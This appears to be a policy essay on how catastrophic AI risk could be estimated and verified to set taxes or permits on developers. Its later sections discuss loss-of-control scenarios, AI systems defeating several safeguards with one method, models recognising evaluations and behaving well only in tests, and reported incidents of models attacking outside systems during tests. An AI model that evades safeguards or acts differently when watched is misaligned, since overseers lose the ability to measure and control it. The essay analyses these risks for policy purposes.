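# Measuring and verifying catastrophic AI risk for charges and permits

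## What a charge or permit on AI risk has to measure

A charge on catastrophic AI risk would require AI developers to pay in proportion to the danger their models pose. Under a permit scheme, a government would fix a total amount of risk, issue rights that add up to that total, and forbid developers to impose more risk than their rights cover. Both ideas come from environmental policy, where governments tax or cap pollution. The catastrophes in question are rare and very large. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, gives as examples people losing control of AI systems and attackers using AI to develop biological weapons that kill much of a population. No such event has happened, so a tax office would have to bill developers based on a modeled probability instead of measured harm.

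### How corrective taxes and permits work

The economist Arthur Pigou set out the case for taxing harm in 1920, and factory smoke was one of his examples. A factory's owner pays for coal and labor but not for the harm the smoke does to the neighbors, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner had to pay for that harm too. Economists call the unpaid harm an externality. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, charges the owner for it. Ideally the rate equals the harm that one more unit of smoke does. The owner then produces less, switches to a cleaner process, or raises prices so that customers buy less.

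A tradable permit fixes the quantity and lets the market set the price. If a government issues permits for a million tons of smoke, factories may emit a million tons in total, and a factory that can cut its emissions cheaply will sell its spare permits to one that cannot.

Charges and permits both require counting units of something, called the charge base. Carbon dioxide is an unusually good one. Burning a liter of gasoline releases a known amount of it, so a tax office can calculate emissions from fuel sales without measuring exhaust. A ton also does the same harm whoever emits it. Lester, replying on an effective altruism forum to a proposal to charge for training powerful models, considered this the main difference from AI. A thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one and pay a thousand times as much, but the first company to train a model at a new level of capability adds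 more danger than the companies that catch up later.

Faivre and Cen hold that a corrective tax needs a base that can be verified from records, that tracks the harm closely, and that the payer can reduce. Carbon meets all of these conditions. They write that the capability, probability and expected harm involved in catastrophic AI risk are "inherently speculative", and that rare events are hard to quantify in advance. This judgment appears in one entry in a table of externalities, rather than in a study of estimation methods, and it may be too quick. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. So people can estimate the cost of an event with no track record, but it is harder to determine whether the estimate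 is good enough to base a charge on.

### Why the bill cannot wait for the damage

A government could wait until a model causes a disaster and then make the developer pay for the damage. Nobody would have to agree beforehand on how likely a disaster is, and a developer that expects to pay for any damage it causes has a strong reason to be careful.

Liability deters a developer less when the damage exceeds what it can pay. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at about $125 billion. Suppose a developer with $500 billion in assets causes a $10 trillion loss. It pays 5 percent of the loss and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the rest. A precaution that would halve the loss to $5 trillion saves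 the developer nothing, because it goes bankrupt either way, so liability gives it no financial reason to take that precaution. After the very worst events, there may also be no court left to collect damages.

Changing the liability rule does not help much when a developer cannot pay for the harm it causes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would make developers strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness. The bill's summary describes harm on a scale that no victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. Strict liability would make it easier for victims to win a judgment, but they could still collect only what the developer can pay. Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers cover the rest. That would make more money available, but Friedman wants each firm's share to depend on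 its riskiness, so someone would still have to estimate that riskiness before the disaster.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work through the choice between billing before and billing after in a formal model. A developer can first try out an algorithm on a limited number of users, then release it to everyone or withdraw it. Each of N households suffers a harm that the paper writes as e², which grows with the number of users. The two taxes are:

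- on realized damage (ex post): T = N × e², which the developer pays once the harm is known;
- on expected damage (ex ante): T = E(N × e²), the regulator's expectation of the same sum, which the developer pays at the start of the period.

If the developer and society agree about the risk and the developer can pay, the tax on realized damage leads a profit-seeking developer to make the same decisions as a benevolent planner. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects a smaller bill and releases too much. At the extreme, a developer that is certain its product is harmless ignores the tax. The economists then add limited liability by assuming that the tax in any period cannot exceed that period's sales revenue. Under this assumption, the tax on realized damage fails at both stages, trial and full release. The tax on expected damage still produces the right decision about full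 release, but not about the trial. In an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show that the developer generally runs the trial on too many people.

The economists prefer compulsory trials, followed by approval or withdrawal, to a tax. A fully correct tax on expected damage would have to be higher for optimistic developers, and since no regulator can see what a developer really believes, every developer would pretend to be a pessimist. In the economists' model, however, even a simple tax leads to the right decision on full release, because the regulator sets it at zero for a beneficial product and at the entire sale price for a harmful one. Only the size of the trial comes out wrong. The model also assumes that the regulator has its own figure for expected damage from the start, and uses it both to set the tax and to decide on approval. Replacing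 the tax with a license would therefore still require an estimate of expected damage.

### Probability times loss

The simplest charge on expected damage is

charge = probability × loss

The charge equals the expected loss, which is the probability that a model causes a catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss. If a given model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the charge is $100 million. If the right probability was 1 in 10,000, the charge should have been $1 billion.

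Experience will not show which of the two probabilities is right. If they are annual and 20 such models are in service for ten years, that makes 200 model-years. The chance of a decade without catastrophe is then about 99.8 percent if the probability is 1 in 100,000 and about 98 percent if it is 1 in 10,000. Because a decade without catastrophe is likely in either case, it is almost no evidence about whether the government has been collecting a tenth of what it should.

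The size of the loss is uncertain too. The losses from Friedman's two disasters differ by a factor of 128. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, a loss as large as Katrina's gives a charge of $1.25 million, and one as large as the pandemic's gives a charge of $160 million.

Most published probabilities of AI disaster are useless for setting a charge or permit. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent. That estimate covers AI as a whole, so it can't be used to bill a developer for a particular model. Someone has to specify exactly what a probability refers to before it can go into the formula.

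A law must first define how many deaths or how much damage makes a catastrophe, and which routes to it count. A definition that covers only biological attacks, for example, leaves out attacks on power grids, which lowers the charge without making anyone safer. A low damage threshold includes smaller, more likely events, which raises the probability and lowers the average loss. Multiplying one probability by one loss then summarizes the risk poorly, so the estimator has to multiply probability by loss for each of several sizes of event and add the results.

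The measurement also has to specify a period. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is roughly 3 in 100,000 over three years of service, so $100 million for one year becomes $300 million for three. Developers can end the period by withdrawing a model that they run on their own servers. But if they publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copies stay in circulation and the period has no natural end.

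A charge or permit could apply to a model, a training run, a deployment or a company. Charging by deployment fits harms that grow with use, but it misses a model that thieves copy before release. Charging by training run covers that case but raises the question of who counts as a developer. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that adapts someone else's model should count. Charging by model leads to disputes over whether a new version is a new model. Charging by company avoids most of these problems but hides which product the risk comes from. Simply adding up figures across units can also count the same danger more than once, for instance when ten deployments share one flaw from training.

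The last choice is which risk to count, and it can change the charge more than any of the others. Inherent risk is what a model would pose without safeguards. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the risk already posed by other available models and tools. Suppose a model has an inherent risk of 1 in 10,000, its safeguards remove nine tenths of that, and rival products already supply nine tenths of what is left. For a loss of $10 trillion, the same facts produce a charge of $1 billion on inherent risk, $100 million on residual risk or $10 million on marginal risk.

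A charge or permit scheme based on marginal risk would follow Pigou, whose tax falls on the harm done by one more unit of an activity, but it would need a rule for dividing shared risk among developers, which carbon taxes never needed. If two developers offer equally capable models that help with the same attack, each can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to what the other already makes possible. Without such a rule, both would pay nothing and the danger would remain.

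### What a wrong estimate does

If a charge is based on an estimate of risk that is too low, the developer pays too little. Faivre and Cen call this undertaxation. Part of the harm stays unpriced, so the developer does more of the harmful activity than it should. For example, a developer that owes $1 billion but pays only $100 million will skip a $300 million safeguard that would have been worth buying. An estimate that is too high keeps useful models off the market. If every estimate were too low by the same factor, the government could fix the problem by raising the rate. Estimates that are too low by different factors are worse, because the developer that understates its risk the most gets the biggest discount.

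With permits, the same mistake lets the true risk exceed the cap. Suppose a government caps the total risk at 1 in 10,000 per year and ten developers each hold permits for 1 in 100,000. If all ten estimates are ten times too low, the true total is about 1 in 1,000, yet every developer is in compliance and the official total stays at 1 in 10,000. Trading can make this worse, because a developer that understates its risk can sell its spare permits to an honest competitor, which then adds real risk of its own under the same cap.

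Economists usually choose between charges and permits using an argument that goes back to Martin Weitzman's work in the 1970s. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarize it, capping quantities is better when the marginal cost of compliance is relatively flat, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large swing in quantity. That argument concerns a regulator who does not know firms' costs but can count what they produce, so it applies poorly when the quantity itself is an estimate. The caps that Guerreiro and colleagues favor limit the number of users, which a regulator can count, whereas a cap on modeled risk would limit an estimate.

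### Existing taxes and proposals

As of early December 2026, no government charges AI developers for estimated catastrophic risk or issues permits for it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes that governments have enacted, lawmakers have proposed or legislatures could adopt. Their tax bases include electricity, water, chips, data, revenue, layoffs and wealth, but not the estimated risk of catastrophe.

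US bills would also tax things other than catastrophic risk. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, found that proposals so far would tax computing power, energy or windfall profits. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes an excise tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Because the tax rises with use, a harmless chatbot with many customers would owe more than a dangerous model with few. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) takes its name from pollution permits but is about making AI more efficient, and the corrective taxes it discusses would fall on electricity, carbon emissions or the number of computations.

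Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* is closer in purpose to a charge on risk. It proposes corrective taxes that would make firms bear the external harms of unsafe development. Faivre and Cen take catastrophic risk seriously as an externality, but they suggest excess-profit and windfall taxes for it, which they concede do not price any particular harm at the margin. A developer that halved its risk would owe the same amount as before, and one that spent its profits on safety would owe less only because it had earned less. Such a tax can pay for oversight, but it gives a developer very little reason to build a safer model.

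The closest existing law to a charge on AI risk is a fee in New York. The state's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI models, creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, and the department may assess fees, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An article on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, describes these as pro rata assessments on large frontier developers that pay for the office's work. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will share the cost of the regulator, which the state can find in a budget.

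## How a probability of catastrophe is estimated for one model

Unlike New York's fee, a charge on expected loss needs a probability. Engineers' standard method for estimating the probability of an accident that has never happened is probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break the accident into steps, give each step a probability and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Large reactors had no record of catastrophic accidents, so engineers could estimate the probability of one from the failure records of parts such as pumps and valves. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to apply the method to AI.

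### A worked example

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much a new model adds to the risk of a biological attack. All the figures in this example are invented.

The regulator starts by choosing a scenario: a small group with no state backing tries to make and release a pathogen. From past cases, analysts judge that there are two such attempts a year. They split an attempt into obtaining materials, producing the pathogen and releasing it. Without AI, a group that reaches any of these steps has a 10 percent chance of completing it, so an attempt succeeds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time. The analysts then ask what the model changes. They find that it helps only with production, where it raises the chance from 10 to 30 percent. An attempt now succeeds 0.3 percent of the time, and the model adds

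2 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.004 successful attacks a year,

or one every 250 years. If a successful attack does $100 billion of damage, the added expected loss is $400 million a year.

That figure is the product of three factors: the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the damage. Suppose each could be three times too high or three times too low. If all three are wrong by that much in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), so the right figure could be as low as about $15 million or as high as $10.8 billion.

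Some of the errors usually cancel. Analysts allow for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible losses. If each factor has a 90 percent chance of lying within its factor-of-three range, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the product is a factor of about 6.7 either way, or roughly $60 million to $2.7 billion. If the errors are linked, for instance because the same pessimistic expert supplied all three figures, the range widens again toward a factor of 27.

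Success at one step can also be linked to success at another. Imagine that one group in ten is highly skilled and completes every step, while the other nine fail at all of them. Each step then has a 10 percent success rate, and multiplying the rates for three steps gives 0.1 percent. But one attempt in ten succeeds, so the estimate is a hundred times too low. To avoid this error, analysts have to ask for the chance that a group completes a step given that it completed the one before.

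Jackson and colleagues found that most current AI risk models assume that their factors are independent, an assumption that is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modeling the links between factors takes a lot of work, because five factors have 10 possible pairs and ten factors have 45.

### Bands instead of points

A reactor's parts obey fixed physics, and engineers can test them one at a time. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that modern AI systems cannot be separated into parts and tested this way. Their decision-making is opaque and changes with further training, and a capable system may fail in ways its designers never considered.

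Under their framework, assessors therefore estimate probabilities in bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than as exact figures. Assessors work through a catalog of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could damage. They take one item at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. Then they trace the path forward from the capability to the harm, and backward from the harm to the conditions it would require. They record their reasons and assumptions at each stage, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

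Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". That seems sensible for finding dangers, but it is awkward for billing. If a developer's model is on the border between the bands for 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the choice of band would change the charge for the $10 trillion loss considered earlier by $900 million, and Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim that their method can make that choice precisely.

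### From benchmark scores to cyber losses

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on AI risk comes from the research organization SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each one they estimated

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

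They split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics. The baseline is a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. To estimate the baseline, they used figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and an expert reviewed each model.

The researchers used two benchmarks to estimate what AI changes. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tested this approach on one step of one attack. Once benchmark scores have been mapped to risk, anyone can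 enter a new model's score and get an estimated loss, which is roughly what a tax office would want.

Getting the mapping is slow. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It needed 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a reason. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers in a workshop, and then answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce estimates for five invented experts. In the simulation, they drew all the factors from one expert at a time, so that a pessimist's figures stayed together.

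In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. In the other two, large-company ransomware and state espionage, expected damage fell, so a charge calculated from those two scenarios would have been negative. The language model's rationale was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the high values that raise an average. At least part of the fall therefore came from how the language model expressed uncertainty.

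The researchers could compare human estimates with the language model's on the small-company scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The human distribution was also so lopsided that its average lay above the range containing the middle half of the results. Since expected loss is an average, a few extreme answers would largely determine the charge. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions, and on this evidence I agree.

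Even perfect versions of these risk models would not give the probability of catastrophe from one AI model. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, so they estimate inherent risk. They also compare a world with AI to a world without it. Two developers whose AI models have the same score would get the same risk estimate, and the calculation would not divide that risk between them.

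Research in 2026 has added alternatives without settling on one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each one's probability depends on those feeding into it. The network estimates the chance that an AI-enabled threat crosses a set limit, and includes defenses among its variables. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues compared this approach with SaferAI's after a workshop with 22 experts, and they expect the field to need several models side by side. They point out that two models can give different estimates of the damage and still show the same precaution helping most. This is enough for choosing precautions, but setting a charge requires an estimate of the amount of damage.

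### Forecasting biological risk

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity has no database of attacks comparable to the decades of breach reports in cybersecurity, so its experts have to reason about events that have not occurred. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical case studies, expert judgment and the frequency of similar events in place of such data. It reports the author's low, middle and high estimates alongside those of reviewers.

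The largest study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters directly estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. Participants then gave a new estimate for each of 13 scenarios in which AI gained a new capability. The experts' median rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With a package of safeguards added to that second scenario, the median fell to 0.4 percent.

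Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

A later study put some of this reasoning to the test. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Some had the internet, and others had the internet and language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results:

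| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median prediction, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The experts had underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test and overestimated how soon they would help with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models can bring people with little training to expert level or above on computer-based tasks. An estimator who measured only those tasks would assign a large effect to a model that had no detectable effect on laboratory work in the 2025 trial. The trial does not establish whether later models would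 help with laboratory work, and the forecasters expected success rates to rise.

After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, the median was 0.7 percent. The forecasters evidently thought that a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would raise the overall risk much less than fivefold, which makes sense if skill is only one of the obstacles. The outbreaks they were asked about also included accidental releases, some of which would have nothing to do with AI.

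The two surveys' estimates are hard to reconcile. According to the first, a model as good as the virologists should have raised the risk to 1.5 percent. The second took place after such a model existed, yet its participants' baseline estimate was 0.3 percent. The surveys had different participants and defined an outbreak slightly differently, so their results are not fully comparable. But a government that had based a charge on the first survey's figures would have billed for five times the risk that the second group estimated.

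### Chains of steps or a direct answer

The chain of steps may be unnecessary if experts can estimate the final probability directly. An expert who has seen everything a model can do may predict the yearly damage better than a calculation that starts from two benchmark scores. The expert can allow for criminals who rush into a line of attack once it becomes profitable, victims who improve their defenses after heavy losses, and governments that step in. A fixed chain omits these responses unless the modeler includes them, and any one of them could change the result more than a better estimate of some step would. Experts may also agree on every step but disagree about the total because they disagree with the structure the modeler chose, and the calculation doesn't show that disagreement.

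The argument for using a chain is that other people can inspect it. Experts asked for a total probability may each picture a different attack, but they are more likely to interpret a narrow question the same way. A developer that objects to its bill can point to the step it thinks is wrong and offer evidence, such as a laboratory trial, which is hard to do if it is given only a total of 1.5 percent. A chain also shows which precautions would lower the risk, and a charge is meant to encourage precautions.

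Narrow questions do not guarantee good answers, though. The question in the laboratory trial was very narrow, and the median virologist still overestimated the success rate with AI almost eightfold. Murray and colleagues asked their experts only about the separate factors, so their study cannot show whether a direct question would have produced the same total. Asking experts for both the factors and the total would be an easy improvement. If the two totals are far apart, either the chain is missing something important or the experts have not thought through their totals.

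### Scenarios nobody listed

Both methods depend on someone having thought of the danger. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An estimator can estimate the expected loss only for the first two groups. If those groups account for a quarter of the true expected loss, a charge based on correct estimates for both will be a quarter of what it should be.

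Participants in a workshop run by Jackson and colleagues raised a similar worry, that many current methods may produce only lower bounds. They are probably right that the lists leave out some risks, but a list's total can still be too high if its entries are exaggerated, as the laboratory forecasts were, and the two errors will not reliably cancel.

Carpenter and colleagues propose repeated rounds in which one team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates their likelihood and cost. They base this on an exercise that the US government sets for terrorism insurers. In the 2024 version, a car bomb spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, with the wind from the southwest. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and medical claims. They don't estimate how likely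 the attack is, because the exercise assumes it happens, so the exercise doesn't show that they can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event.

Writing scenarios down can also reduce an estimate, since a vaguely imagined catastrophe may seem less likely once someone has to spell out how it would happen. But I suspect that a longer list will more often raise the total. A developer's bill would then go up because somebody thought of a new scenario, even though its model had not changed.

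### Why loss of control is harder

In a misuse scenario, a person intends the harm. Analysts know roughly what criminals and terrorists want, and have some idea of how often they try and where they fail. A loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Jackson and colleagues note that such scenarios have no historical analogues. There is no record of attempts to count, and it isn't obvious what should count as an attempt. There is also no agreed catalog of steps like the one for cyberattacks.

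The effect of safeguards is also harder to estimate. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail at once 0.1 percent of the time. But a system trying to get past them may use the same method on all three, which could raise the figure to nearly 10 percent. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

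Tests also provide an estimator with less information. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, an estimator can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 percent of the time. This holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised the concern that models can recognize when they are being evaluated. Even if the 0.3 percent limit were valid, it would be far too high for a system that people use millions of times a day.

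Some harms may not be attributable to a single model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies a biological attack as a linear path involving a single agent, and contrasts it with harms that arise from interactions among several AI systems and can't be traced to any one of them. An estimator could perhaps put a probability on a harm of the second kind, but would still have to decide which model to assign it to.

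### Dividing a joint risk

The same question comes up for ordinary misuse as soon as several developers offer similar models. Take the invented biological example again. One capable model adds $400 million a year in expected loss. Suppose that a second developer's equally capable model raises the total to $500 million, because it gives attackers another chance to find a weak safeguard, and that a third raises it to $540 million. There are at least four ways to bill the three developers, in millions of dollars a year:

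| Rule | First to arrive | Second | Third | Total collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare each model with a world without AI | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Compare each model with a world that has the other two | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Charge what each added when it arrived | 400 | 100 | 40 | 540 |
| Average over every possible order of arrival | 180 | 180 | 180 | 540 |

Charging each developer for absolute risk, as in the first row, collects more than twice the expected loss, while charging for marginal risk, as in the second, collects less than a quarter of it. If any one developer withdrew its model, the expected loss would fall by only $40 million, so each marginal-risk bill is correct on its own. But if each developer earns $50 million from its model, all three will pay their $40 million and continue, earning $150 million in total while imposing an expected loss of $540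 million.

Marginal risk also shrinks over time. The first developer's marginal risk was $400 million at launch but falls to $40 million once the others catch up. Wisakanto and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found open models only slightly behind closed ones, which suggests that the decline can be quick. A developer could speed up the decline by publishing the weights of a slightly weaker model, since its main product would then add little to what was freely available.

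Charging by order of arrival avoids the shortfall and puts most of the bill on whoever introduced the danger. Lester, the forum commenter who contrasted AI developers with motorists, suggested a similar scheme in reply to Sammet and Wale, who had proposed taxing models by their size and training data. Under Lester's version, only models with at least, for example, 30 percent as many parameters as the leading one would pay, and the levy would rise with how far a model exceeded that threshold. This approach would discourage racing to be first, but it would also charge the second and third developers little for keeping a danger in circulation, and if the first one withdrew, somebody would have to recalculate everyone else's bill.

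The last row uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Murray and colleagues use it to divide an increase in cyber risk among the factors behind it, and a regulator could apply the same method to developers. The shares always add up to the total. In the example, three developers that each stood to earn $50 million would all withdraw. But a third developer that stood to earn $100 million would also withdraw, because it would owe $180 million even though its model adds only $40 million of risk. No rule in the table both recovers the whole expected loss and charges every developer exactly what its own decision adds.

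Three of the four rules also need an estimate of what would happen without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that baseline to become harder to observe as attackers build AI into their work in ways outsiders cannot see.

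## Who makes the estimate and who checks it

Someone has to choose the baseline, the scenarios and the probability of each step, and any of those choices can change a bill severalfold. Five kinds of estimator could do it:

| Estimator | What it can see | What it gains from a low figure | What it gains from a high figure | Who pays it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | All its own records, including those on unreleased models | A smaller charge and easier sales | A reputation for candor | Itself |
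| Government institute | Whatever the law or the developer lets it see | Goodwill from developers and from ministers who want investment | Protection from blame after a disaster | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever its agreement with the developer covers | Continued access | A reputation for toughness | Donors or the developer |
| Expert panel | Published evidence and anything the organizer obtains | Very little | Attention and funding for its field | The organizer |
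| Insurer | Answers to its questions, and its own claims records | More customers | Higher premiums, if customers stay | The developer, through premiums |

The developer knows the most and has the strongest reason to understate the risk. An expert panel has little reason to bias its estimate but can still be wrong, as were the virologists who overestimated novices' laboratory success despite having no stake in the answer. An insurer loses its own money if its estimate is too low, but only up to the policy limit. If it sells $1 billion of cover against a $10 trillion loss, 99.99 percent of the loss falls on other people, and the insurer has no financial reason to estimate that part well.

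A government institute without legal powers can test a model only if the developer agrees. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic. But Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. So far, most published evidence on individual companies' risk comes from developers and from evaluators they have given access.

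### Anthropic's assessment of itself

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first that the company published under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic planned a new one every three to six months. It gave these ratings:

| Threat | Rating, February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Sabotage by AI models inside powerful organizations | Very low but not negligible |
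| Automated research and development in key fields | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The ratings cover all of Anthropic's activities, including models used only internally. For each threat, Anthropic considers both the marginal risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. Both take safeguards into account, so they are forms of residual risk. Neither comes with a rule for dividing a shared risk among companies.

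Anthropic gives priority to sabotage severe enough to raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50 percent or more. This increase is proportional, and Anthropic does not state the base likelihood. A 50 percent increase would add half a percentage point to a base of 1 percent and five points to a base of 10 percent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a more detailed structure. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. In outline, Anthropic argues that:

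- its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed;
- the expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low;
- unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior is very unlikely;
- the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low;
- safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment;
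- safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the pervasive kind;
- its analysis of possible threats is sufficient;
- the risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low.

This is close to the chain of steps in a probabilistic risk assessment, but with words instead of numbers for the likelihoods. Suppose two readers calculate the risk of catastrophe from pervasive misalignment by multiplying the probabilities of covert capabilities, misalignment and a failure of safeguards. One takes "unlikely" as 10 percent, "very unlikely" as 1 percent, and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe as having a 25 percent chance of failure, which gives a risk of 0.025 percent. The other chooses 30, 5 and 40 percent, and gets 0.6 percent. Both readings are fair, but for a $10 trillion loss they give charges of $2.5 billion and $60 billion.

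The words also don't show how the claims depend on one another. Anthropic bases its rating of "very unlikely" for pervasive misalignment on four weaker findings. Its alignment tests and its experience with earlier models each support "unlikely", while experiments with adversarial training and a review of the actual training each support "somewhat unlikely". Four weak findings can support a stronger one if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. But a model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them could undermine several of the findings at once. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had already disagreed with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, mainly about the model's awareness of evaluations.

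In August, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, which replaced its sabotage category, "low" instead of "very low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). Anthropic conceded that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

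That concession would have large financial consequences under a charge. If the two words stood for neighboring orders of magnitude, a developer that believed the evidence supported either would have a strong reason to choose the one with the lower charge.

The August report discloses more than a company with something to hide would want. It reveals an eleven-month gap in bioweapon filters, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes as more serious than the new rating. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing unflattering facts it could have left out. But Anthropic wrote the report when no payment depended on its contents, so its candor is weak evidence of how developers would report to a tax office.

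No major developer appears to have published a probability of catastrophe for one of its models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, but these are thresholds that trigger precautions. xAI's 2025 framework set numerical limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about weapons, but these apply to how often a model complies in a test. Converting that rate into a probability of catastrophe would also require estimates about attackers and their chances of success.

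### What METR found

METR has checked Anthropic's ratings several times in 2026. It has agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but has repeatedly found the supporting evidence too weak.

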